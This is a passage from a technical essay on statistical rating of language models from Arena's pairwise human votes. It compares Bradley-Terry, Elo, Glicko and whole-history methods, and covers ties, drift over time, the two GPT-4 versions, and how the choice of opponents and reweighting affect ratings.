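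The penalty barely affects the rating for the ordinary record, but it largely determines the ratings for the perfect records. A lead of 584 points can come from ten straight wins with a weak penalty or from a hundred with a penalty ten times stronger, so anyone who publishes ratings for nearly unbeaten models should also publish $\lambda$.

In Bayesian terms, the ridge penalty corresponds to a prior belief that strengths follow a bell curve around zero, and the penalized fit returns the most probable ratings given that prior and the votes. The prior also lets regularized software rate two groups of models that were never compared with each other, by placing both groups around the same average. The ratings look complete, but the gap between the groups comes entirely from the prior.

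### Arena's change of method in 2023

By December 2023, Arena had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. LMSYS gave two reasons to stop using the Elo update. Arena had the complete history of every battle in one place, whereas chess needs a rule that players around the world can apply game by game. Most of Arena's models were also static, because their weights were available and didn't change. Commercial models behind an interface could change, so LMSYS tried to request fixed versions of them and began to rate dated versions of GPT-4 separately instead of pooling their votes.

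The switch barely changed the mean ratings, since both methods adjust ratings to bring predicted wins closer to actual wins. It mainly improved the confidence intervals, which had been too wide because they included the effect of shuffling.

Some projects now report both Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* reports a Bradley-Terry fit alongside its Elo ratings because Elo ratings depend on the order of the match-ups.

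### Arena-Rank and the current fit

Arena's original code was part of LMSYS's FastChat repository. Nobody has maintained that code since Arena became a company, and Arena-Rank has replaced it. According to LMArena, the new package runs more than 30 times faster. The speedup comes partly from JAX, a library that compiles numerical code and computes derivatives automatically, and partly from calculating confidence intervals with a formula instead of refitting the model on many resampled sets of votes. The package also gives more weight to kinds of battles that are rare in the data, so the win totals it matches are weighted.

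Arena-Rank separates data preparation from model fitting, so a user can prepare one set of votes and run several versions of the model on it. This makes it easy to check how much a published rating depends on a choice such as the weighting. The package's example is about a dozen lines of code and uses a public set of votes from July 2025.

Arena promises in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data, but it releases only a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can check that the method works as Arena describes and refit the released votes, but they can't recompute the current ratings.

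The fit itself has grown since 2023. In May 2026, when Arena began to count battles that it had inserted into one-model chats, Arena found two biases in the new votes. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the earlier turns of the chat. The regression form makes such corrections easy, because each one is an additional column. For the left-hand bias, the formula becomes

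$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + b\,d)}},$$

where A is the model on the left, $d$ is 1 for a battle inserted into a chat and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the advantage of the left side. The fit estimates $b$ together with the strengths. Arena applies both corrections to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

An added column also changes what the ratings depend on, because the fit must now match the number of left-hand wins in inserted battles as well as each model's total wins. Two models with the same schedule and number of wins can therefore get different ratings if more of one model's wins came from appearing on the left.

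### Four methods on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared the Bradley-Terry fit with Elo, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko refines Elo by tracking how uncertain each competitor's rating is and adjusting the rating more while it is still uncertain. In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually toward the winner of a randomly chosen battle, and the models that attract more walkers rank higher.

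The human votes came from two datasets. The first had 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model. The second came from SLAM, a tool for controlled comparisons, and had 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

Their main measure uses chains of three models in which X won most of its battles with Y, and Y won most of its battles with Z. A method keeps the chain if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z. They also fitted each method on three quarters of the battles and scored its predictions for the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

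| Method | Chains kept, Arena | Chains kept, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The Bradley-Terry fit kept the most chains in both sets of votes, but its lead over Elo on SLAM may be only five chains. All four SLAM percentages correspond to whole numbers of chains out of 120, which suggests that 120 was the total. Bradley-Terry would then have kept 68 chains and Elo 63.

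Counting chains also has more basic problems. A majority of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 90 to 10, and a pair that met three times counts as much as a pair that met a thousand times. In the SLAM data each pair met about 52 times, so the win rate between two equal models has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and many majorities must be due to luck. A good method should sometimes overrule a narrow majority when results against other opponents favor the other model, but doing so lowers its score on this measure. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps between ratings. A perfect score may be impossible, because if X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the votes contain three chains and a ranking can keep only one.

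The prediction scores reverse the order of Elo and Bradley-Terry on the Arena data. Daynauth and colleagues calculate these scores by comparing the number of wins a method predicts with the number that occurred, not by checking how often the method picks the winner of a battle. If the overlap is the smaller of the two numbers, a method scores 0.91 when it predicts 60 wins for a model that gets 50.

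Their explanation for the poor Bradley-Terry score is that the fit overestimates models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo with its 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This is hard to reconcile with the win-total condition. On the votes used for the fit, GPT-4 Turbo's expected wins must equal its actual wins, and on a randomly chosen quarter of the battles the two should still be close. The fit can be wrong about particular opponents, but it can't greatly overestimate a model's total wins. It seems likelier that the score and the fit treat ties differently, or that pairs with few battles add noise.

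Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo. In one of their tests, two separate averages over 10,000 shuffles of the SLAM battles still ranked two models in different orders. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced sets of votes and Glicko for large, uneven ones like Arena's. The case for Glicko is weak because it kept fewer chains than Elo on that kind of data. It also updates ratings in sequence, so they again depend on the order of the battles. Its real advantage is more cautious ratings for models with few battles, which a Bradley-Terry fit can also provide through a penalty or accurate confidence intervals.

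The choice of method made little difference on the balanced SLAM data, where the Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a plain ranking by win rate, compared with 0.91 on Arena. The win-total condition implies this pattern, because a balanced schedule leaves little for the fit to correct.

### Ties as half a win

The original Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses, but ties are too common to ignore. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses a log of 1.8 million Arena battles, in which 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad".

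If a tie counts as half a win, as LMSYS chose in 2023, $W_i$ is model $i$'s wins plus half its ties, and the rest of the fit stays the same. A single tie is then enough to give a finite rating to a model that won all its other votes.

Counting each tie as half a win shrinks the gaps between ratings. If A wins 48 of 100 battles against B, loses 24 and ties 28, its average score is 62%, which gives it a lead of 85 points. Without the ties, A has won two thirds of the battles, and its lead is 120 points. The 85-point lead predicts A's average score, while the 120-point lead predicts how often A wins when the voter has a preference.

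The ranking is usually the same whether ties are kept or dropped. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, ratings without the ties had a correlation of 0.999 with the main ratings. But a correlation can't show whether the gaps between ratings all grew by the same factor, so it would be just as high if dropping the ties had widened every gap by 40%.

### Models with a separate chance of a tie

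Roger Davidson proposed a version of the model in 1970 that treats a tie as an outcome of its own:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j + \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and when it is zero, the formula is plain Bradley-Terry. The odds of a win against a loss are still $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$, so a rating gap keeps its meaning for battles with a winner. The fit matches the total number of ties and each model's wins plus half its ties. It uses the same per-model totals as the half-win method, but without shrinking the rating gaps to account for ties.

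In the example with 28 ties, $\nu$ is 28/√(48 × 24) = 0.82, and the lead is again 120 points. Davidson's formula then predicts ties in 29% of battles between models with equal ratings, 28% when the gap is 100 points, 26% at 200 and 19% at 400.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published an older alternative in 1967 that uses a threshold. Model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \kappa\gamma_j)$, where $\kappa$ is greater than 1, and the probability that neither model wins is the probability of a tie. The threshold can be read as the smallest difference between two answers that a voter notices, and $\kappa$ sets its size.

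Both versions use one tie parameter for the whole leaderboard, which is a strong assumption. Two versions of the same model may write nearly identical answers and tie far more often than two unrelated models with the same rating gap. Giving every pair its own parameter would remove the assumption, but nobody could estimate the parameter for pairs that have never been compared. A compromise is to give each model one or a few numbers that describe its tendency to tie, and to combine the two models' numbers in each battle. The number of parameters then grows with the number of models instead of the number of pairs. Fang and colleagues point to recent extensions for ranking language models that use outcomes richer than a win or a loss.

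### Equal models or an easy prompt?

Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats the tie as evidence that the models are close in strength, but the result may instead be due to the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, a mediocre model and an excellent one will probably tie.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. They used four rating systems that update after each battle to predict whether the next one would be a win, a loss or a draw. Then they repeated the runs without updating the ratings after draws.

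Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made the predictions slightly better, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live. On the image battles, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates brought no gain, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

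The "Bradley-Terry" system in this experiment updates ratings after each battle instead of fitting all votes at once. It moves the two ratings by a fixed step times the difference between the actual and predicted results. This is the Elo update in different units, except that a draw counts as both a win and a loss, so it moves the ratings twice as far. Elo predicted worse than the other systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points, but the gap between it and this version of Bradley-Terry probably reflects the step size rather than a difference between the two rating models. The experiment also doesn't show that dropping ties would improve a fit of all votes at once, where a single tie can't move a rating far.

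GPT-4.1 then graded 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts. If draws normally make up 35% of votes, they would make up about 48% on the easiest prompts. Most other grades made no clear difference. The rating gap between the models also made little difference. Draws were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

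The link between ties and easy prompts is good evidence that ties carry information about the prompt. The weak link between ties and the rating gap is weaker evidence than Tang, Zhang and colleagues suggest. Davidson's formula makes ties more likely between close models, but only slightly at small gaps. In the example above, it predicts 29% ties for equal models and 26% at a gap of 200 points, a ratio of 0.89. If most gaps are below 200 points, the tie rate should therefore be nearly flat whether or not ties reflect equality.

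The draws may also include both ties and "both are bad" votes, since their share is close to the 36% that the two make up together in the Arena log. If so, they combine easy prompts that both models handled with hard ones that both failed, which would blur any relation between draws and difficulty.

The gaps on a leaderboard therefore depend on the mix of prompts and on the buttons that voters see. If a platform attracts easier questions, ties become more common, and counting them as half-wins pulls all the ratings together even though no model has changed. Arena's inserted battles widen the gaps because they never end in a tie. If everyone who would have voted for a tie skips the vote instead, the 85-point lead from the earlier example becomes 120 points in those battles. When ratings combine both kinds of battle, the lead will fall somewhere in between, and it can grow just because the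 share of inserted battles grows.

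## When models or voters change over time

A Bradley-Terry fit ignores the order of the votes. This loses no information if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable. But if model A beat model B in 60% of their battles in May and 50% in October, the order carries information, and the fit gives a win rate close to an average of the two months. Someone choosing a model in October would want the October figure instead.

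### What can change, and how it looks in the votes

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name. For example, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that ChatGPT's underlying model handled some tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. Suppose the old version has a true rating of 1,200 and the new one 1,150, and each receives half the votes. Fitting all the votes together then produces a single rating of about 1,175, which is wrong for both versions. The change is visible in the model's win rates, which drop against all opponents on one date while results between other models stay the same.

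A shift in voters or prompts affects many pairs of models at once, even when the models' weights are fixed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that writes unusually good Russian could have gained points over this period without any change to its weights.

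Voters also became harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely reduced the rise, which also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart. The data contain no prompt text, so the questions may still have become harder in subtler ways. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024.

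Higher standards can therefore change the rating gaps between models without changing their order, if a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner. If those votes make up 70% of the total, it leads by 83 points. If their share falls to 56%, a drop about as large as the one between January and August 2024, the lead shrinks to 66 points.

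Changing a model's opponents does no harm if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, because the fit accounts for their strength. If the formula is only roughly right, a model may do better against weak opponents than its rating predicts and worse against strong ones. Its rating then falls when strong new models replace weak old ones, even though its win rate against each opponent stays the same. Retired models can't collect new votes. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, withdrawing one of four models during a shift in tasks changed the final order.

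### The two versions of GPT-4

Until December 2023, Arena pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4, called 0314 and 0613 after their dates in March and June. When LMSYS separated them, the older version scored 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152. The 49-point gap implies that the older version would win about 57% of battles between the two.

Some users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the ratings seemed to support them. LMSYS gave three possible explanations:

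- Arena's users really did prefer the March version.
- The users had changed around July, in the prompts they wrote or the way they voted.
- The comparison was unfair because the March version had never met the models that joined after July.

The existing votes could not settle the matter. OpenAI's service had switched automatically from the March version to the June version on 27 June, and Arena had then retired the March version. Every vote for the March version was therefore older than every vote for the June version. Let $R$ be a version's true rating and $s$ the number of points that the voters, prompts and opponents of a period added to GPT-4's rating. The votes determine only the sum of the two for each period, so

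$$49 = (R_{0314} - R_{0613}) + (s_{\text{early}} - s_{\text{late}}).$$

This equation holds whether the 49 points come entirely from a true difference, entirely from a change in conditions, or from some combination of the two. More votes of the same kind would have made the 49-point estimate more precise, but they would not have shown how much came from each source.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had gone through the same change of versions, offered a partial check. Its June version was rated 6 points higher than its March version, so conditions after June can't have lowered every rating, though they may still have lowered GPT-4's. On the frozen pairs in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner was 4 to 6 percentage points lower from December 2023 on than in May. A model with a 200-point lead wins 76% of its battles, and a fall to 71% would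 reduce that lead by 44 points. This could explain most of the GPT-4 gap, although the early figures come from few votes and a small set of models.

In a direct battle, both versions answer the same prompt for the same voter on the same day, so the conditions are equal and $s$ cancels out. The March version should win about 57% of these battles if people prefer it as much as the ratings implied, and about 50% if only the conditions had changed. With around 200 battles, not counting ties, a 57% win rate would be two standard errors above 50%.

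LMSYS brought the March version back to collect such votes, along with new battles against other models. After 1,000 new votes, its win rates against them were holding up. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* includes a later leaderboard table, which lists the March version at 1,185 points with 33,499 votes and the June version at 1,158 with 51,860. The table dates from about the end of March 2024, because Claude 3 Opus leads it and The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that Claude 3 Opus first took the lead then.

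The gap had shrunk from 49 points to 27, or from a predicted win rate of 57% to 54%. Most of the March version's votes were probably new by then. GPT-3.5 Turbo's March version, which was on Arena only in May and June 2023, appeared in just 5,841 battles, and GPT-4's March version is unlikely to have appeared in many times more during those months. So people seem to have preferred the older GPT-4, but by less than the first comparison suggested, and changed conditions seem to have produced much of the rest of the original gap. The 27 points come from battles with all opponents, so direct battles between the two versions could give a different result.

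### Testing whether the order matters

A permutation test checks for exchangeability without requiring a guess about what changed. It makes use of the Elo update's dependence on order, which is otherwise a weakness:

1. Run the Elo update on the votes in their true order and record the final ratings.
2. Shuffle the votes at random and run the update again from the same starting ratings. Repeat this many times.
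3. Average the ratings from the shuffled runs, and measure how far each run lies from that average, including the run in the true order.
4. Count the shuffled runs that lie at least as far out as the true one. If there are hardly any, the order carried information.

A Bradley-Terry fit would not work for this test because it gives the same ratings whatever order the battles are in. The K-factor sets how many past battles the final Elo ratings reflect. With a large K, they depend mostly on recent battles, so the test can miss a temporary change early in the record.

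Tang and colleagues used this test to reject exchangeability for online chess (p = 0.01). That is about the lowest p-value that 100 shuffles can produce, so it doesn't show how extreme the true order was.

No one seems to have published a permutation test of this kind on language-model votes. Tang and colleagues also had Arena votes, but they report the result only for chess.

A plain shuffle of Arena's battles wouldn't tell us much, because it would spread each model's battles over the whole record, including years before its release. The true order could then look unusual even if every win rate had stayed constant. A better test keeps the schedule of battles and shuffles only the results within each pair of models. If the true order still looks unusual, and earlier results didn't influence which models met later, this suggests that win rates changed or that the same visitor cast runs of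 related votes.

Other evidence shows that the order of Arena votes matters. The rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs is more than nine standard errors from zero. Tang and colleagues added running Elo ratings, computed only from earlier battles, to a Bradley-Terry regression on Arena votes. If strengths were fixed and the formula were correct, these ratings would improve the fit only by chance, but they improved it far more than that ($p < 10^{-10}$). Changing strengths would produce this result, but so could a formula that is wrong for some pairs.

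### Separate entries and time windows

The simplest remedy is to give each version its own entry. Arena does this with dated snapshots, and in September 2025 it listed one image model separately for each company that hosted it. Separate entries avoid blending the results of different versions, but someone has to know when the model changed. They also divide the votes, and splitting a record in half makes the standard error of each rating about 41% larger.

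A time window drops old votes instead. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. It gave no reason. A shorter window tracks change better but leaves fewer votes. The table shows this tradeoff for a model that gains 2 points a month and receives 3,000 votes a month, all with a winner, against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known.

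| Window | Votes | Standard error | Points behind current strength | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3,000 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 months | 9,000 | 3.7 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 18,000 | 2.6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 36,000 | 1.8 | 12 | 12.1 |

Three months is the best of these windows here. If the model's weights were frozen and the voters didn't change, the longest window would be best, because the rating would have no changes to lag behind.

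### Ratings that move with time

Glicko, the refinement of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, lets that uncertainty grow again as time passes. If $c$ sets how much strengths may change in one period, an uncertainty of $u$ points becomes

$$\sqrt{u^2 + c^2 t}$$

after $t$ periods without a battle. With $c$ = 10 points a month, an uncertainty of 30 points grows to 46 in a year, and the next result moves the rating about 2.3 times as far. Keeping the uncertainty at 30 takes about 13 evenly matched battles a month. Keeping it at 5 takes about 3,900, a high price if the model never actually changes. The version of Glicko that Tang and colleagues compared with Elo leaves this growth out, so their results don't show whether it helps.

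Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, estimates a curve for each competitor instead of only a current rating. Later battles can therefore correct earlier ratings. With equally spaced periods, it maximizes

$$\ln L(\theta) - \sum_i \sum_t \frac{(\theta_{i,t+1} - \theta_{i,t})^2}{2w^2},$$

where $\theta_{i,t}$ is the log-strength of model $i$ in period $t$. The second term penalizes sudden changes. When $w$ is close to zero, strengths hardly move and the result is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When $w$ is very large, each period gets almost its own separate fit. One could also choose $w$ model by model, holding frozen models constant and letting hosted ones move.

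Whole-history rating is one of the dynamic Bradley-Terry models, which treat strength as a function of time, as Fang and colleagues describe. Rating 427 models monthly for a year would mean estimating 5,124 numbers instead of 427, with so little data for each that the estimates have to be smoothed over time. Too much flexibility can also make predictions worse. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) reports that a purely dynamic model predicted 912 held-out results from the video game less well than a model that also included a stable strength for each team. Stable strengths should matter even more for language models with frozen weights.

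### Comparing scores from different dates

A model with time-varying ratings must fix their overall level at every date. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) does this by making all strengths add up to 1 at every moment. This convention is legitimate, but it makes an unchanged model appear to decline whenever its competitors improve. The average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. If Arena had reset that average to 1,000 each month, an unchanged model would have lost 245 points over that period.

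Published ratings of unchanged models also move for other reasons. The table compares LMSYS's December 2023 ratings of three fixed versions of GPT-4 with the later ratings in Tom's Guide.

| Model | December 2023 | About March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 1,217 | 1,251 | +34 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1,201 | 1,185 | −16 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,152 | 1,158 | +6 |

A shift of the whole scale would have moved all three by the same amount. Based on its 7,007 votes in December, GPT-4 Turbo's rating had a standard error of roughly 5 points, so chance explains only part of the difference. New opponents, prompts and voters could explain the rest.

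Changes to the rules can move ratings too. In January 2026 Arena began to filter votes more consistently, and it warned that scores might change more for models with few votes. In May it started adding two months of older votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats, and said scores could shift slightly. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

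Comparing ratings from different dates requires reference models that stay the same and continue to be compared with other models. A single reference model can fix the overall level of the ratings, but any error in its rating shifts every other score. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, uses 20 reference models and keeps the results among them frozen. It fits each new model separately against this set, so adding a model later can't change earlier scores.

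Frozen references can also correct for drift in the share of "both are bad" votes. For each model, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from the model's own drift. This reduced the average rise in the share from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

To compare scores across two published lists, one can average the score changes of the frozen models that appear on both and subtract that average from the newer scores. In the table above, the average change is 8 points. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo is still 26 points higher than before and GPT-4-0314 is 24 points lower, although neither model changed. A new model that beats an old model's earlier score by 20 points on such lists may therefore be no better, and direct battles between the two would be a much safer comparison.

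## How the choice of opponents affects a rating

A Bradley-Terry fit corrects exactly for the strength of a model's opponents only if the formula is true. Otherwise, the schedule (how often each pair of models meets) can change the ratings and even their order, and collecting more votes on the same schedule doesn't remove this effect.

### The same win rates, three different orders

Let $P_{ij}$ be the true chance that model *i* beats model *j*, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turn log-odds into a probability. With plenty of votes, the rule that actual wins equal expected wins becomes

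$$\sum_j n_{ij}\big[P_{ij} - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every model } i.$$

If some set of ratings reproduces every win rate, each bracket is zero and the numbers of battles $n_{ij}$ don't matter. Otherwise some brackets are positive and some negative, and the fit can only make them cancel, with how much each one counts depending on $n_{ij}$.

No ratings can exactly describe the three models from the earlier example, where A beats B in 60% of their battles, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in only 55%. The table shows their ratings under four schedules, with the three ratings averaging 1,000 points in each.

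| Pairs that meet | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1,035 | 1,000 | 965 | A, B, C |
| Only A–B and B–C | 1,070 | 1,000 | 930 | A, B, C |
| Only A–B and A–C | 1,035 | 965 | 1,000 | A, C, B |
| Only A–C and B–C | 1,000 | 1,035 | 965 | B, A, C |

In the third row, C is rated 35 points above B, although B would win 60% of their battles. B and C never meet, so their relative ratings depend only on their results against A, which does better against B than against C.

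### Independent opponents and the average win rate

Tang and colleagues prove that when a schedule draws each model's opponents independently of the model itself, the resulting order has a clear meaning even if the formula is wrong. A battle between *i* and *j* then has probability $q_i q_j$, where $q_i$ reflects how often model *i* appears. Some models may appear more often than others, as long as they do so equally for every opponent.

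The proof is short. Put $q_i q_j$ in place of $n_{ij}$ in the condition above and divide by $q_i$:

$$\sum_j q_j P_{ij} = \sum_j q_j\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The left side is model *i*'s average win rate against the common pool of opponents. The right side is $f(\theta_i)$, where

$$f(x) = \sum_j q_j\,\sigma(x - \theta_j).$$

This function is the same for every model, and it rises with $x$. A model with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher rating. (The sums include an imaginary battle of each model against itself, which adds the same half win to both sides.)

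Ranking models by average win rate gives the right order under strong stochastic transitivity, where a higher-placed model does at least as well as a lower-placed one against every opponent. It can give the wrong order under weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the higher-placed model win at least half its battles with any lower one. For example, a model that beats every rival 51% of the time would be first in a head-to-head order, but a rival that loses to it narrowly and wins 90% of its other battles would get the higher rating.

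Arena's votes don't meet the theorem's condition that opponents be drawn independently. Independent draws would give a correlation near zero between the ratings of the two models in a battle, but Tang and colleagues measured 0.37, close to the 0.40 they found for online chess. One reason is probably that LMSYS chose to concentrate votes on pairs of similar strength. Another is likely that a new model can meet only the models still in service, which tend to be strong.

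### Five models on a chain

Tang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the schedule of matches is badly misleading. Five models have a true order of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their win rates satisfy strong transitivity. Only four pairs play each other, all equally often.

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 99% | 4.60 | 798 |
| 2 beats 4 | 70% | 0.85 | 147 |
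| 4 beats 5 | 51% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 3 beats 5 | 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

These pairs form a chain with no loops, 1–2–4–5–3, so the fit can match all four win rates exactly. Adding log-odds along the chain gives the ratings. With model 5 set at 0, model 4 is at 0.04, model 2 is at 0.04 + 0.85 = 0.89, and model 1 is at 0.89 + 4.60, which is 5.48 when computed from unrounded values. Model 3's rating of 4.60 comes directly from its battles with model 5.

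Model 3 therefore leads model 2 by 3.71 in log-odds, or 644 Elo points. The formula predicts that model 3 would win 97.6% of battles between the two, but its true win rate against model 2 is 40%.

Models 4 and 5 cause the problem. They are almost evenly matched against each other, but model 4 wins 30% of its battles with model 2, while model 5 would win only 1%. Model 3 gets a high rating because it meets model 5, which it almost always beats. Model 2 would beat model 5 just as often, but it meets only model 4 and the nearly unbeatable model 1.

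Confidence intervals do not reveal this error. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 battles on this schedule and refitted the ratings to 100 random resamples of them, a method called the bootstrap. The 90% interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for model 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for model 3. Because the intervals don't overlap, the wrong order looks certain, and more votes would only narrow both intervals.

If all ten pairs met equally often, the same win rates would put model 2 about 65 points ahead of model 3. That gap predicts a 59% win rate for model 2, very close to the true 60%. The formula is equally wrong in both cases, so the 709-point difference between them comes from the schedule.

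This is an extreme case, with two 99% win rates and as few links between models as possible. Models on Arena meet many more opponents, and most of the gaps between them are far smaller. How large the errors are there depends on how well one score per model fits the votes, which has to be tested separately.

### How Arena chooses the pairs

In 2024 LMSYS proposed drawing each pair *a* with a probability proportional to the amount by which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate:

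$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a + 1}}.$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair and $v_a$ is the estimated variance. If two pairs have equal variance, one with 100 votes is about 32 times as likely to be chosen as one with 1,000. In 2025, Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was using this rule, and they recommended that it do so.

Arena's current policy is looser, describing a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment. The current text omits this example, but Arena may still follow the practice.

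Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. So up to 80% of battles may involve a model that nobody outside its company can identify. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer accessible, if a newer one exists in the same series, or if several companies offer cheaper and strictly better ones.

Arena also states that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because the fit reweights the votes.

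### What reweighting repairs

The reweighted fit divides each vote's loss by the chance of drawing that pair:

$$\min_\theta \sum_t \frac{1}{P(a_t)}\,\ell_t(\theta),$$

where $a_t$ is the pair that met in battle $t$. LMSYS included this formula in its 2024 paper, and in July 2025 Arena introduced what it called an improved scheme, which weights battles inversely to how often they appear. A pair with 100 votes then counts as much in total as a pair with 10,000.

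Weighting every pair equally corrects for uneven vote counts. Suppose that, for the earlier models A, B and C, the pairs A–B and B–C each have 10,000 votes while A–C has only 100. An ordinary fit puts A about 139 points above C because the direct battles between them have almost no weight. Weighting the three pairs equally reduces the lead to 70 points, as in the first row of the table. If every pair on a leaderboard has votes, reweighting imitates a uniform schedule, so the theorem applies and models are ranked by their average win rate against the whole list.

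"Unbiased" is accurate in this limited sense. As Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, the weighted ratings estimate a fixed target, the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. Without the weights, different sampling policies can lead to different rankings, however many votes there are. The reweighted scores can still predict individual pairs badly. In the example with A, B and C, they give A a 60% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 55%.

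Weights also can't help with pairs that never meet, because there are no votes to weight. LMSYS's guarantee for its win-rate estimates requires every pair's chance of being drawn to stay above some positive minimum, but a model retired in 2023 can't meet one released in 2026. In the five-model example, the four pairs already have equal weights, and any other positive weights would give exactly the same ratings, because the fit matches all four win rates whatever the weights are.

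Sargent and colleagues use a judge model's predictions in place of the missing votes, and correct the judge's bias using the human votes they have. They prove that an imperfect judge reduces the amount of random sampling needed but can't eliminate it.

Even when every pair of models meets equally often, the ratings being estimated depend on which models are included. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time. Among these three, A ranks first. Now suppose a company adds four exact copies of C. If a battle of a model against itself or an exact copy counts as half a win, A's expected wins from one battle against each of the seven models are 0.5 + 0.6 + 5 × 0.55 = 3.85, and B's are 0.4 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.60 = 3.90. B now ranks first, even though A still beats it 60% of the time. Real leaderboards also contain several versions of the same model, although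 they are rarely this similar.

Reweighting also makes ratings less precise. If a model has 10,000 votes against one opponent and 100 against another, a plain average of its results has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Giving the two opponents equal weight raises the standard error to 2.5 points. Arena noted wider confidence intervals and more tied ranks after the change in 2025.

Having few battles makes a model's rating noisier but doesn't lower it on average. Reweighting changes how much each opponent counts toward the rating, without adding evidence about the model. LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank is therefore a little misleading when it presents reweighting as fair treatment for models with fewer battles.

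### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues examined how Arena's schedule worked in practice. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Their data cover 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers.

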